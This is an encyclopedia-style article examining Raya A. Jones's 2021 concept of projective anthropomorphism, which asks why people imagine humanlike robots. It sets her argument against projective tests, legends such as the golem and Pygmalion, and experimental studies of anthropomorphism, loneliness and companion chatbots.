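# Raya A. Jones on projective anthropomorphism: the humanlike robot as a dialogue with ourselves

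## The article and its central idea

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. People do it to cars, computers and animals, and very readily to robots. Most researchers study what happens when a person meets a robot, and which of the robot's features prompt the reaction. The psychologist Raya A. Jones asked instead why people imagine humanlike machines at all, and why they told stories about them for so long before anyone could build one. In *Projective Anthropomorphism as a Dialogue with Ourselves* (2021), she coined the term "projective anthropomorphism" for an unconscious bias towards anticipating humanlike characteristics in robots. She traces this bias partly to people's anxieties and wishes about their own existence.

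Jones mainly discusses social robots, physical machines that interact with people in places such as homes, schools and hospitals. Jones (2017), in *What makes a robot 'social'?*, ties the definition to the place a robot takes in people's lives. A robot nurse might enter a patient's social world, while a robot surgeon or janitor in the same hospital would not. Search engines and automated response systems fall outside the definition because they have no body. Some labour-saving appliances blur the boundary a little, as Jones mentions research on American households whose members gave their robot vacuum cleaners names, genders and personalities. A social robot does not have to look like a person. Jones (2017), in *Archaic man meets a marvellous automaton*, lists forms ranging from androids to creature-like and purely utilitarian robots, and adds that in some cases a technician operates the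 robot entirely by remote control.

### Jones's work and the article's place in it

Jones took a PhD at Cardiff University in 1996 and, according to a profile at The Conversation, has been a Reader in Social Sciences there, a senior academic post, since 1997. Her research concerns the self. One strand draws on the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Gustav Jung, who held that unconscious contents of the mind reach awareness through symbols. Another is dialogical and treats the self as several "voices" or positions in constant exchange with one another and with the voices of other people. The title of the 2021 article draws on both.

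Jones began writing about robots with *Personhood and Social Robotics*, which Routledge published in November 2015 with a 2016 date. In it, Jones examined how people who talk about social robots come to describe machines as persons, and how that talk affects ideas of personhood. Two papers followed in 2017. In *Archaic man meets a marvellous automaton*, Jones traced the image of the artificial human through legends and fiction and found that it stays much the same while its meaning changes from one culture to the next. In *What makes a robot 'social'?*, Jones argued that a robot cannot be an authentic social agent without dialogicality, the capacity to take a personal stance towards others and have them recognise it as one.

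The *International Journal of Social Robotics* accepted Jones's article on projective anthropomorphism on 27 April 2021 and published it online on 25 May. The article then appeared in volume 14, on pages 2063 to 2069, so some citations date it to 2021 and others to 2022.

Jones's seven-page article is conceptual and reports no experiment or survey. She reviews what psychologists have meant by projection, collects examples from stories and from talk about robots, and then speculates (her own word) about the needs that imagining humanlike machines might serve. The article therefore cannot establish that the bias exists, or how common or strong it is. Jones makes the more modest claim that the term "projective anthropomorphism" identifies a class of phenomena omitted from models of people's reactions to robots, and she leaves the question of its usefulness to later work.

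### Cog, and three ways of being anthropomorphic

Jones starts from two forms of anthropomorphism that roboticists already know. In reactive anthropomorphism, a person responds involuntarily to a robot's looks or behaviour as if it were human. In proactive anthropomorphism, a designer deliberately gives a robot humanlike features. Jones treats these as the two ends of one dimension, from involuntary to deliberate. Projective anthropomorphism is a second dimension that crosses the first.

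Cog, a humanoid robot built in the 1990s by Rodney Brooks and his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), illustrates the scheme. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, visited the laboratory and described meeting Cog in her book *Alone Together* (2011). Cog had a face, made eye contact and followed her movements. Turkle knew that it was a machine, but she still "had to fight [her] instinct" to treat it as a person, and caught herself thinking of it as "him".

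Turkle's reaction is an example of reactive anthropomorphism, though she had every reason to be on guard against it. Jones reads the anecdote alongside a two-step theory that Złotowski and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which a fast, intuitive judgement first classes an object as humanlike and slower reflection may then correct it. Turkle's account fits the theory, since her first impression was immediate and correcting it took effort. Jones calls the experimental support for the theory tentative, and one visitor's recollection adds little to it.

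Cog's builders chose to give it a face and a gaze. "We don't want our robots to be aliens," Brooks told MIT News (1994) while the project was under way, explaining that Cog should be able to interact with people in a real sense. His test of success was that the graduate students should feel bad about switching the robot off. The builders' proactive choice is thus connected to Turkle's reaction, because Brooks hoped for a machine that would stir people in something like the way Cog stirred her.

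Explaining the robot's design and people's reaction to it still leaves open why anyone would want a machine that they would find painful to switch off. Psychological theories of anthropomorphism, such as the three-factor theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), explain when people will see human qualities in a thing in front of them, but not why people wanted to make it. Brooks did have a scientific reason for Cog's form, the hypothesis that humanlike intelligence needs humanlike interaction with the world, and a sceptic could argue that curiosity about human intelligence is motive enough. That is a good reply for Cog alone, so Jones needs a wider pattern to answer it. She points to the tales of artificial people that humans have told for millennia, most of which had no research programme to advance. She also argues that curiosity like Brooks's is itself a case of people contemplating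 their own nature, and she thinks that a machine model of the mind leaves out exactly the "spark" that makes them do so.

A laboratory measurement of Turkle's visit would not include what she did afterwards. She fitted the experience into a larger story about people and technology, which she published in *Alone Together*. Readers of the book who never saw Cog know it as a figure that looked at its visitor and nearly passed for a "him", so for them it is already a robot of the imagination.

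Jones distinguishes the projective form from the other two by its object. The reactive and proactive forms concern an actual machine, even when it is only an image on a screen or a design concept, while the projective form concerns the robot that people have in mind with or without a machine. Without this distinction, if the first dimension runs from involuntary to deliberate, the projective form would seem to belong at the involuntary end, beside Turkle's reaction, because it is an unconscious bias. Jones calls the second dimension "orthogonal" to the first, which in mathematics means at right angles, so that a position on one axis does not determine the position on the other. She proposes no measure for either axis, so the word can only be a figure of speech here, and it overstates the separation. Jones herself suggests that popular images of humanoids may prompt people to build and invest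 in humanlike machines, in which case the projective form contributes to the proactive one.

Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) also offer an alternative to the first dimension in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*. They use "anthropomorphism" when users perceive humanlike qualities in a robot and "anthropomimesis" when developers design such features into it. These terms are close to Jones's reactive and proactive forms, but the distinction depends on who is responsible for the humanlike quality, the perceiver or the designer. This is probably the clearer distinction, because Turkle and Brooks were doing different things and it is hard to say what would lie halfway between them. Neither definition, however, covers Jones's subject, a person who has never met a robot and has no plans to build one but still pictures it with a face.

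### What "dialogue with ourselves" means

The "dialogue with ourselves" that Jones describes is more public than private introspection. She takes the idea from depth psychology, a group of theories, including psychoanalysis, that look for the unconscious sources of what people do and imagine. On this view, people become aware of their unconscious preoccupations by expressing them in an image, a story or an object. The artificial human is one such expression. For example, someone tells a story about a manufactured being that walks and talks. Listeners find it funny or frightening, other tellers change the ending, and eventually an engineer tries to build it. At each step, people are responding to a figure that people created, and through it to their own preoccupations, which for Jones include the awareness of being a separate self and the fear of death. They need not know that this exchange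 is happening. Jones calls it "tacit" and says that it takes place "collectively as well as individually".

Jones described an everyday example of projective anthropomorphism in 2017, before she had the term. She observed that people who think about a future with robots tend to picture their usual surroundings, with family, friends and colleagues, then replace some of the people with machines and leave everything else the same. Then they debate whether this future would be good or bad to live in. On Jones's reading, they are debating a copy of their present relationships with a few of the parts replaced. No robot has done anything to prompt the picture, and the real machines may turn out quite unlike it.

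Jones starts from a premise similar to the simpler claim that a user projects a mind onto the robot in the room, but applies it outside the encounter between one person and one robot. Turkle made a version of the simpler claim in a 2006 talk, describing robots as "Rorschachs, projective screens for individual concerns". In the Rorschach test, a clinician asks what a patient sees in ten inkblots and looks for the patient's preoccupations in the answers. On this comparison, a lonely person who finds a companion robot sympathetic would be reading their own loneliness into the robot.

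Jones has several reasons for thinking a robot is a poor inkblot. Its definite appearance and programmed mannerisms give it a character of its own, and it responds to people. Paro, a robot seal for use in care homes, makes eye contact and behaves differently when stroked gently than when handled roughly, so its behavior does much to shape a user's impression of it. People also bring expectations from their culture to any robot, and these differ between, say, Japan and the United States. Her main objection is that the inkblot comparison takes the existence of robots for granted, when that is what she wants to explain. If every robot disappeared tomorrow, Turkle's users would no longer have robots to project onto, but the projection that interests Jones would continue, as it did for centuries before robots existed.

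The definition still leaves a gap, because a bias belongs to an individual mind and the phenomena Jones collects under the term are mostly public, such as myths, science fiction and turns of phrase. A story can stay in circulation because it is exciting or publishers can sell it, so its survival does not show that each reader leans unconsciously towards humanlike robots. To infer the bias from the stories, Jones needs a theory of how shared images arise from individual minds, and her argument depends mainly on that theory.

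### Uptake since 2021

Few other studies use the term. Keren Mazuz and Ryuji Yamazaki (2026) use it with a different meaning in *Developing an effective care model to empower caregivers to use a humanoid*, a study of dementia care at a day-care centre in Israel for older people with cognitive decline. After two visits to observe the ordinary routine, they brought in RoBoHoN, a commercial humanoid robot from the Japanese company Sharp, for two group sessions. The first lasted 25 minutes and included seven older adults, and the second lasted 35 minutes and included twelve. The robot understood only English commands and sang partly in Japanese, while everyone around the table spoke Hebrew, but the participants took to it anyway. They treated it as a little boy, called it "Moshe" and read the red light in its mouth as a tongue sticking out. One woman's concern for the "boy" led her to talk with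 the social worker about motherhood and family.

Mazuz and Yamazaki argue that this was more than a novelty effect and that it fits projective anthropomorphism. Their evidence cannot rule out novelty, because the sessions were few and short, the researcher relied on field notes without recordings, and nobody introduced another unfamiliar object for comparison, a test they recommend for future work. The fit with Jones's concept is also loose. In her scheme, people who see a small figure with a face and a voice and treat it as a child are showing reactive anthropomorphism. Mazuz and Yamazaki also quote the sentence about robots as "Rorschachs" as Jones's explanation of her concept, but the sentence is Turkle's, and Jones quoted it to distinguish her own idea from it. The conversation about motherhood does partly resemble what Jones describes, since an artificial child brought a real concern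 into the open. But it took place around one table in response to one machine, and the study does not address her question of why people imagine and build such machines.

No one appears to have replied to Jones's article at length, whether to criticize it or to develop its idea further. No one appears to have tried to measure the bias, either.

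## The argument from psychological theory and from stories

Jones needs a theory of projection to infer an unconscious bias from shared stories, and psychologists have several. They use "projection" for processes that serve different purposes, and some of these uses contradict each other. Jones reviews the main uses before choosing the one that suits her argument.

### The kinds of projection

In its simplest sense, projection is a cognitive bias in which people assume that others share their own traits, good and bad, or wrongly see in others traits they believe they lack. Sigmund Freud used the term more narrowly for a defence in which a person avoids recognising an unwelcome trait in themselves by perceiving it in someone else. Jones cites the social psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues, who argued in 1998 that there is good research evidence for the bias but hardly any for the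 defence.

Freud's version has since found a little more support. *Evidence that projection of a feared trait can serve a defensive function* (2003) reports two experiments. In the first, the experimenters told participants that they were high or low in repressed anger, then let some of them rate an ambiguous person for anger. Those told they were high rated the person as especially angry, and the ones who had the chance to give this rating then produced the fewest signs of anger in a word-completion exercise. The second experiment tested dishonesty instead, and participants who could attribute it to someone else reported especially little of it in themselves. These results do not help Jones much, because the participants were judging another person, and she wants to explain why people imagine a being that does not exist.

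Jung gave projection almost the opposite purpose. He thought that people first meet an unconscious part of themselves in someone else, and become aware of it only when they recognise it as their own. Projection in this sense is a healthy route to self-knowledge. In 1946 the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein described a pathological form, which she called "projective identification". A person splits off parts of the self and places them in someone or something else, which then seems possessed and controlled by those parts.

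The last sense comes from personality testing. Lawrence Frank introduced the term "projective" in 1939 for a group of tests, on the assumption that people reveal their private worlds when they respond to material with no obvious right answer. The Rorschach inkblot test is one example. In the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), which Henry Murray and his associates developed in the 1930s, the test-taker tells stories about a set of cards that show ambiguous scenes, except for one blank card. In the House-Tree-Person test, the test-taker draws a house, a tree and a person.

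Jones chooses this sense because an imaginary robot, like a figure in a drawing, doesn't represent any particular person. Freud, Jung and Klein were mainly concerned with how people perceive other people, which they can do wrongly, but no one can misperceive a person they have made up. She finds the closest analogy in the House-Tree-Person test. She writes "whimsically" that it is as if someone had told our species to draw a human and it had drawn a humanlike automaton. She also speculates that the word "robot" works somewhat like a card from the Thematic Apperception Test, since people readily put the robot into stories that make it humanlike.

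The drawing analogy suits Jones better than Turkle's comparison of robots to Rorschach blots, because a drawing, unlike an inkblot that is there before anyone looks at it, exists only because someone made it. Jones's complaint that robots are not passive screens is weaker against Turkle. Turkle wrote in the London Review of Books (2006) that machines like Paro win people over by pushing "'Darwinian' buttons", so she did not think that users supplied everything themselves.

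### What projective tests can support

Drawing tests have a poor scientific record. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) concluded that the overwhelming majority of signs in human figure drawings had negligible or zero validity. It discusses an earlier review that found support for only 2 of 30 signs proposed by the psychologist Karen Machover, who had, for example, linked large eyes to suspicion. Scorers also often disagreed about House-Tree-Person drawings. Machover's "body-image hypothesis", that a drawn figure embodies the person who drew it, is especially close to Jones's analogy. The evidence for the hypothesis was mixed and mostly negative. In one study, pregnant women did not draw figures with wider waists than other women did.

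Later work on the House-Tree-Person test is more favourable, though not consistently so. Guo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the screening and predicting characteristics of the house-tree-person drawing test*, pooled 30 studies with 6,295 participants and found that 39 of 50 common features predicted mental disorders. The drawing of the person was the weakest of the four predictors they compared, but its reported odds ratio (2.16) lies outside its confidence interval (2.22 to 3.49), so this ranking is unreliable. In a larger analysis of tree drawings, Guo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Tree Imagery in Drawing Tests for Screening Mental Disorders*, found that 24 of 45 features were predictive. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The House-Tree-Person test is not valid for the prediction of mental health*, reached the opposite conclusion using deep neural networks.

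Both meta-analyses compared people who had a disorder with people who did not. Lilienfeld and colleagues had warned that such comparisons make a sign look more useful than it would be in ordinary practice, where most people do not have the disorder. A more basic difficulty for Jones's argument is that a depressed person may draw a small, sparse tree because drawing is an effort, and the tree need not symbolise anything. Guo and colleagues deliberately avoided overgeneralising from psychodynamic interpretations in the 2026 analysis. In the earlier one, Guo and colleagues noted that some researchers take a chimney as a sign of family conflict and others as a sign of warmth and openness.

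The other two tests have a better record, but mostly for purposes unlike Jones's. *The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (2013) reports that Rorschach scores have an average correlation of 0.27 with outside evidence such as diagnoses, but only 0.08 with what people report about themselves. In *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices* (2015), long-standing critics of the test accepted four categories of scores, which relate to cognitive impairment and thought disorder rather than the private preoccupations that clinicians hoped to find. Lilienfeld and colleagues found modest support for a few ways of scoring the TAT, including one for the need for achievement. Woike and McAdams objected in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity* that this review understated the test's validity.

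Jones's reply is that she borrows the broad conceptual basis of projective tests, not their methods. Her critics partly support her, since Lilienfeld and colleagues call it "relatively uncontroversial" that people's needs and experiences influence how they interpret ambiguous things. If Jones claimed only that human concerns shape the robots people imagine, the failure of most drawing signs would not matter. But she also infers people's needs from the finished picture, and that inference often fails in the tests.

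Children's drawings of Santa Claus illustrate the danger. Children draw him larger as Christmas approaches, which could reflect his growing importance to them. But Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that children also see more pictures of him then, and may draw him larger and in more detail for that reason. People may likewise imagine robots with faces because most of the robots they have seen in films and newspapers had faces. Jones accepts that journalists choose pictures of humanoids because readers recognise them, but she thinks the persistence of the image still needs a psychological explanation, which she looks for next.

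### From the picture to a need

Jones calls her explanation the semiotic robot hypothesis. Here "semiotic" means that the robot is an object of talk and imagination, with meanings that go beyond any actual machine. According to the 2021 article, the image of the humanlike automaton has lasted because it fulfils a deep human need. Jones relies on Jung's definition of a symbol as "the best possible expression at the moment for a fact as yet unknown". A dove that stands for peace would not be a symbol by this definition, because people already know what it stands for. If the artificial human is such a symbol, nobody can simply state its meaning, and Jones only suggests some things it might express.

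Her main suggestion is that it expresses the experience of being a separate, autonomous self. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm defined man as the animal that can say "I", and Jones adds that an animal with this awareness also fears death. Otto Rank, an early follower of Freud, argued in 1914 that the figure of the double in myth and literature might express a wish for immortality. Jones extends this idea to artificial humans, which she admits is "a step beyond Rank".

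She then turns to mirrors. Children begin to recognise their own reflection at around eighteen months. Experimenters test this by putting a smudge on a child's face and seeing whether the child touches it. Elephants, dolphins and magpies also pass such tests. The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan thought that human infants also get their first idea of an "I" from this image outside themselves. In his theory, people never find a complete self within, so they keep defining themselves through what is not them, which he called the Other. On Jones's reading, people make humanlike artefacts as further mirrors of this kind.

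She argues that the habit is old, citing figurines that people in Europe carved from mammoth ivory between 40,000 and 35,000 years ago. They include a lion-man discovered in Germany in 1939 and the Venus of Hohle Fels, reportedly the oldest undisputed depiction of a human being.

Jones marks most of this as speculation. She uses that word for the deep need and the link with selfhood, writes that Rank's idea "may" apply to automata, and introduces the mirror comparison with "as if". She is less cautious about the figurines, which she treats as evidence of a psychological constant, the motivation to turn material into something that looks like us. The carvings show that people made human likenesses very early, although the lion-man is only half human. They do not show that people all made them for the same reason. Jones quotes archaeologists who believed that each type of figurine from European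 Russia had its own symbolic meaning, and she accepts that nobody can know for certain what the carvings meant to their makers.

### Three legends

Written stories are a better test because they give some indication of what their tellers meant. Jones compares three legends in a 2017 paper. The earliest appears in a collection of the Taoist sage Lieh Tzu's teachings from about 350 BC. A craftsman named Yen Shih presents King Mu with a figure that walks, sings when he touches its chin and strikes poses in time when he touches its hand. When it flirts with the ladies of the court, the king is ready to have Yen Shih killed, so the terrified craftsman pulls it apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. He puts it back together, and the delighted king asks whether human skill can equal the Creator's. Joseph Needham, a historian of Chinese science, took the story to mean that natural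 causes explain everything, including human behaviour.

The golem story from Central European Jewish folklore has a similar form but a very different moral. A rabbi makes a man out of clay and brings him to life by magic to help the community in troubled times. The golem lacks a soul, because only God can give one, and the result is disastrous. Yen Shih earns admiration for his work, but the maker of a golem is in some sense competing with God.

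In the Roman poet Ovid's version of the myth, Pygmalion is a sculptor who disapproves of how women live and carves one out of ivory instead. He falls in love with the statue, and the goddess Venus brings it to life. Readers usually take this as a male fantasy of the perfect woman, and Jones observes that Ovid's statue has neither a name nor a voice. She also mentions that the roboticists Oh and Park began their history of "empathic interaction" between humans and robotic creatures with the myth, although Ovid describes no empathy between the sculptor and the statue. Their history is a good example of the process she describes, in which people keep an old image and give it a meaning that suits them.

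The golem fits Jones's later theory best. One folklorist she cites calls it "us, but without a soul", so thinking about the golem is a way to think about what makes people human. The stories fit Rank's wish for immortality much less closely. Yen Shih's automaton survives being taken apart, as no living body could, but Needham's interpretation gives this no importance. Pygmalion wants a wife, and his statue is not a double of himself, though a follower of Lacan could still describe it as the Other through which he defines himself. Because Jones can draw on Fromm, Rank and Lacan, she could find a need behind almost any story that contains an artificial person.

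Jones also chose her examples because they contain a humanlike machine. The Taoist legend mentions two other inventions, a wooden kite that could fly for three days and a ladder for reaching heaven, so its author could imagine wonderful devices without a human shape. But the makers of both stop boasting when they hear about Yen Shih, which suggests that his humanlike machine impressed the storyteller most.

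### Is the robot an archetype?

For Jung, an archetype was an inherited element of the human mind that gives rise to similar images in different times and places. In 2017, Jones gave reasons to resist classing the artificial human as an archetype, while calling that conclusion tempting. The figure appears in ancient China, Roman poetry and Jewish folklore, but stories about automata are unlikely to be older than machines. One could trace them back to a more ancient image, perhaps the one behind the prehistoric figurines, but nobody knows what the figurines meant. In written records, the meanings differ, whereas Jung required an archetypal image to recur "in identical form and with the same meaning". Finally, the robot of modern science fiction is a deliberate creation with known predecessors.

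The word "robot" shows how such an ancestry works. Karel Čapek introduced it in his 1921 play *R.U.R.*, about artificial workers who revolt. His brother suggested the word, which comes from a Czech word for serf labour. Čapek spent most of his adult life in Prague, a city associated with the golem legend. When the Japanese adopted the word, it lost its overtones of servitude and became associated with a local tradition of mechanical puppets. This history can be explained without an inherited image, but Jones did not rule one out, since the same unconscious process could produce the motif repeatedly while people consciously gave it different meanings.

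Jones's account of the semiotic robot changed between the two papers. In 2017, she contrasted it with theories in which a culture's ideas gather around an existing archetype. She put social processes first, and thought that people's talk about robots gradually settles into a standard humanoid figure. She treated the figurines as a reason for doubt, and wrote that none of the motif's psychological functions coincide with engineers' reasons for building automata. In 2021, she started from the deep need and used it to explain why the figure survives. She now treated the figurines as evidence of a lasting compulsion, and suggested that the popular image may itself motivate people to build humanlike machines.

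The two accounts are compatible, because a need could explain why people take up the image and social talk could explain its form. But Jones does not argue for the change, and the 2017 version has the advantage that it assumes less. If storytellers borrow from one another and adapt what they borrow, the image can last for centuries without meeting any need specific to it. The best evidence for something more would be similar stories from cultures that had no contact. The Taoist and Jewish legends may be such a pair, but there is a simpler explanation even for them, which is that human beings are already a familiar example to anyone who wants to imagine a thing that moves and speaks for itself.

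### One species, and no comparison

The analogy with the drawing test also lacks a basis for comparison. A clinician can learn something from a very small tree only because other people draw larger ones, but Jones has only one species to consider. Her adaptation of Frank's definition makes this problem harder to see. Frank wrote that the tests reveal a "peculiar, individual way of organizing experience", which Jones changes to a "peculiarly human way". Frank's phrase refers to what distinguishes one person from another, and comparing people with each other cannot show what distinguishes humans as a species.

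Jones recommends cross-cultural work as a next step, which could show, for example, which concerns Japanese and American robot stories express. She could answer that this work would provide the missing comparison, but it would identify differences between cultures, and she proposes a need that all humans share.

It is also hard to say what evidence would count against that need. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe the same problem with figure drawings, where one defender of the method explained that disturbed people may draw figures either too large or too small. Jones likewise counts both hopeful and frightening robot stories as instances of projective anthropomorphism. It would weaken her case if people preoccupied with death were no more inclined than others to imagine humanlike robots, or if people who had seen few pictures of humanoids did not expect robots to have faces, but Jones names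 no such finding. Projective anthropomorphism could be useful without being falsifiable if it were only a label, but she defines it as an unconscious bias, and whether people have that bias is a question of fact.

### Whether robots can want anything

Jones assumes without argument that robots cannot really want anything. She calls this "the obvious" when discussing one of her examples of anthropomorphic language, a scholarly paper with the subtitle "Why Robots Might Not Want to Steal Your Job". But her 2017 paper had quoted the view of Rodney Brooks, the builder of the robot Cog, that a robot could in principle want things, because humans are machines too.

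The bias Jones proposes, towards expecting humanlike robots, could exist even if some robots really did have wishes. Similarly, a person who expects every stranger to be hostile is biased even if the next stranger turns out to be hostile, because the expectation did not come from evidence about that stranger. Jones could therefore have left open whether robots can have wishes. She would have lost only some of her examples, since a sentence about what a robot wants might be a plain description if the robot had wishes.

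In *The Subject of AI*, Black and Johanssen (2025) give an argument about ChatGPT where Jones only makes an assertion. They also draw on Lacan. They argue that a human becomes a subject by being born into a world of language and rules, and through early relationships, conflict and repression, and that none of this applies to a chatbot. This is a reason to deny that ChatGPT is a subject in Lacan's sense, but someone who thinks wanting requires much less need not accept that it wants nothing.

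Like Jones, Black and Johanssen ask what the technology reveals about the desires of its users and developers. They use a different part of Lacan's theory, the "big Other", an imagined authority that people suppose to have the answers. ChatGPT seems to play this role because it has a reply to everything. Its mistakes strengthen the likeness, since for Lacan the big Other is always incomplete. Black and Johanssen also keep the comparison, which Jones gave up, with a psychoanalyst who reveals little and so serves the patient as a blank screen. They think that a chatbot can do something similar, although they call the parallel metaphorical at best.

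Black and Johanssen study an existing machine and the people who use it, so their work is closer to Turkle's than to Jones's discussion of legends. They also share Jones's main difficulty. They infer what a chatbot's developers unconsciously desire from a short exchange in which it promises never to keep secrets, but they offer no evidence from the developers themselves.

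## What experiments and surveys show

Psychologists have tested several ideas about why people see human qualities in machines. None of the studies below set out to test the unconscious bias Jones proposes, but they are relevant to her argument. If an existing theory already explains why people expect robots to be humanlike, there is less reason to propose an unconscious bias. Jones also attributes the bias to a deep need, so it matters whether people's needs affect how they see machines at all.

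### Three factors

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out their three-factor theory in *On seeing human* (2007). One factor concerns what people know, and the other two concern what they want.

The first factor, "elicited agent knowledge", is a person's knowledge of humans and how easily it comes to mind. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge when something unfamiliar seems to behave like a person. A robot with eyes and a voice should therefore seem to have more of a mind than a robot arm that does the same job.

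"Effectance motivation" is the wish to understand what other agents do and to deal with them successfully. If a robot vacuum cleaner keeps going back to the same corner, its owner may explain this by deciding that it likes it there. On this account, a machine that people struggle to predict or control should seem more human than a reliable one. The last factor, "sociality motivation", is the desire for company. It implies that a lonely owner of a companion robot will see more humanity in it than an owner with plenty of friends.

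### A fast judgement and a slower one

The three-factor theory is about when people anthropomorphise, while *Model of dual anthropomorphism* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2018) is about how they do it. In its two-step model, which Jones applied to Turkle's meeting with Cog, people make a fast first judgement, and slow reflection overrides it only if they have the motivation and the mental capacity. This would explain why people behave politely towards computers and then deny, when asked, that they think of them as human.

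Their experiment had 40 students in Japan host a quiz modelled on the television game "Jeopardy!". The contestant was Robovie R2, a machine-like robot with a head and arms, which an assistant controlled from the next room. It always got three questions right and two wrong. With some students it reacted emotionally, for example by raising its hands and exclaiming "Yippee", and with the others it stayed neutral. After the quiz, to make some students reflect, the researchers told them that they would have to explain their questionnaire answers. They told the rest that their answers would be anonymous.

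The questionnaires measured deliberate judgements. To measure automatic ones, the researchers flashed a picture of a robot for a tenth of a second and then gave the students half a second to classify a silhouette as a human or an object. They expected the robot's emotions to affect both measures and the instructions to affect only the questionnaires.

The results did not support this hypothesis. Students did attribute more human traits to the emotional robot (3.7 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), and they rated its performance higher (72.6 against 63.85 out of 100) although it had given the same answers. But its emotions made no difference in the silhouette task, and the instructions had no significant effect on either measure.

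Złotowski and colleagues proposed their model after the experiment to explain one pattern in the data. Students who saw more human traits in the robot also rated its performance more highly if they expected anonymity, but the two ratings were unrelated among students who expected to explain themselves. The researchers inferred that the first group had reported their automatic judgements even on the questionnaires. This is weak evidence for the model because each group had only 20 students, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ.

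The silhouette task also correlated weakly and negatively with the other measures, so Złotowski and colleagues questioned whether it measured anthropomorphism. They knew of no validated indirect measure to compare it with. Anyone testing for Jones's bias would face the same difficulty, because people cannot report an unconscious expectation on a questionnaire.

### Robots that nobody has met

Jones complains that such theories explain only brief reactions to a robot that is present, "as if in a vacuum". This is fair to the quiz experiment, in which each student spent about five minutes with the robot. It is less fair to the three-factor theory, which defines anthropomorphism to include the "real or imagined behavior of nonhuman agents". Someone who has never seen a household robot would probably picture one using what they know about human helpers, along with any robots they remember from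 films. The first factor would then lead them to a humanlike picture even if they had no special bias about robots. *On seeing human* also includes predictions about cultural differences. People in Japan and the United States have grown up with different robot stories, so the theory could allow for Jones's contrast between their expectations.

The theory would still leave some of what interests Jones unexplained. Knowledge from fiction cannot account for the first stories about artificial people, and knowledge of humans explains the shape of an imagined machine but not the wish to imagine one. The theory's two motives might help if someone extended them from interpreting agents to inventing them, since Pygmalion, for example, wanted company. Jones ends her discussion by suggesting that people build humanlike things as if to find out how "human" works. This is close to effectance motivation,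 except that people are trying to understand themselves.

Even with this extension, the theory would not imply that the artificial human expresses a sense of separate selfhood or a fear of death. It also would not explain what meeting the robot Cog meant to Sherry Turkle. A good case study might, but we could hardly expect that of a general theory of when people anthropomorphise. Projective anthropomorphism therefore does not reduce completely to the cognitive theories, but Jones has the least evidence for the part they don't cover.

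*The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* (Airenti, 2018) gives an account in some ways closer to Jones's. Adults as well as children accuse a wall of hurting them or blame the rain for spoiling their plans. Airenti thinks they do this because they treat the wall or the rain as someone they can address, not because they believe it has a mind. In earlier work, Airenti made a similar point about ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist. People from its creator's laboratory talked to it at length, although they knew it was a program.

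Złotowski and colleagues reply that people also attribute minds to robots in pictures and videos, which they cannot interact with. Airenti's account could perhaps meet this objection if it included imagined conversations, and it would then also apply to the robots of legend. These conversations would be a kind of dialogue, as in Jones's title, but they would come from an ordinary habit of conversation, without requiring a hidden preoccupation.

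### Loneliness and the wish for company

Loneliness is a useful test case for explanations based on need, because researchers can measure it and the three-factor theory makes a clear prediction about it. Jones, however, does not claim that people imagine robots because they are lonely.

In 2008, Epley and colleagues reported that lonelier people anthropomorphised more, and that making participants feel lonely had the same effect. In *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Chambers (2024) reports that later results were more mixed, particularly in studies that tried to induce loneliness.

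Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated the correlational part of the work with 885 people in the United States, asking about technological gadgets, pets and supernatural beings. The study was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before data collection, so the researchers could not adjust their predictions to fit the results. They found weak to no support for a link between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism. People did anthropomorphise gadgets more when they felt less able to control them, as one would expect from effectance motivation.

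This is much better evidence than a small study with an open-ended analysis, but it has limits. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the experiments that induced loneliness. A reviewer was also concerned that participants had anthropomorphised very little overall. If nearly everyone scores near the bottom of a scale, a real difference between lonely and less lonely people may not show up. Xiao and colleagues also reused the original study's gadgets, so a critic could blame the result on dated materials, although the reviewer pointed out that a study with new materials could have been dismissed as not a proper replication.

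Jianning Dang and Li Liu found the opposite effect in three Chinese studies that Hedrih (2023) describes in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*. The first study divided 299 adults into a group that recalled feeling connected to other people, a group that recalled feeling disconnected, and a control group. All watched a short video of a man knocking over a robot, then rated how far it could think, feel pain or have free will. The connected group gave the highest ratings. The disconnected group's ratings were about the same as the control group's, though the three-factor theory implies they should have been higher.

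Dang and Liu attributed this to people's interest in robots. In their second study, of 200 adults, people who felt more connected were more interested in interacting with robots, and those with more interest anthropomorphized robots more. In the third, false feedback persuaded some participants that they were very interested in robots, and they then saw more human qualities in them. These participants may have answered in line with what the researchers had just told them about themselves. No participant in the three studies met a real robot, which makes the results less useful to designers but arguably more relevant to Jones, who is concerned with robots that people know only from pictures and descriptions.

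A longer study suggests that lacking company and wanting it have different effects. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 people, of whom 155 finished. They assigned some to chat with the companion chatbot Replika for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and the others to play word games. On the first day, everyone completed a 20-item loneliness scale and answered three questions about whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment.

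Chatbot users' loneliness on the first day had almost no relationship with how humanlike they later found Replika (a correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Their wish to connect had a correlation of 0.40 with how humanlike they found it. The word-game players also attributed some mental qualities to their games, perhaps as if to an opponent, but the correlation with their wish to connect was not significant (0.07).

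Guingrich and Graziano suggest that loneliness might be a poor predictor because people who have been lonely for a long time may distrust others and lose the motivation to seek them out. This would also fit the Chinese results, since people who feel connected may be more open to further company, including a robot's. This explanation is compatible with the sociality factor but makes it harder to test. If both loneliness and connection can increase the desire for company, researchers have to measure that desire directly rather than infer it from a person's circumstances.

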